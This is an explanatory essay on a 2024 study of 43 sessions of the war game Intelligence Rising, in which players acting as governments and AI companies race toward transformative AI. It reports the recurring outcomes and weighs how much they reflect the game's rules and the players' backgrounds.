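In a war game, several people make the decisions and no single author controls the plot. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

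Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team divides its researchers between projects and takes up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty, hacking a rival or blockading Taiwan. It can keep its choices secret. The game builds towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, its safety depends partly on a dice roll.

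The same things happened again and again:

- Companies sided with their own governments, and teams stole each other's models and research.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.
- A few games produced a treaty to slow down or develop the AI jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke it.
- No team ever delayed deploying its AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

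The games that went well usually involved early cooperation between the two governments, and often a pause in development before the most advanced systems. The facilitators came away more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries.

Some of these patterns follow from the rules. The designers deliberately let companies outpace any government that didn't act early, so governments were usually too slow. American teams had to pass extra tests to nationalise a company, which helped make China look better coordinated. American elections, decided partly by a dice roll, came every two turns and often upset earlier agreements. The game also had set conditions for winning, so a team that waited on the last turn gave up its chance to win. Formal models predict that cooperation breaks down when players know the end is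 near.

The results depend on the players as much as on the rules. Most players came from Europe and North America, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Teams playing China tended to be cautious and consistent about safety, which is evidence of how Westerners interested in AI risk expect Beijing to behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The three facilitators also designed and refereed the game, and they later recalled what happened with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

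The results that neither the designers nor the players would have wanted deserve the most attention. Many players who knew a great deal about the dangers of AI still deployed it. But a real president would have more to fear than a player does, because people could die. The designers could learn more by changing one rule at a time, for example by hiding which turn is the last, or by inviting Chinese officials to play China. If the side that was behind still attacked after these changes, the rules would be a less likely explanation.
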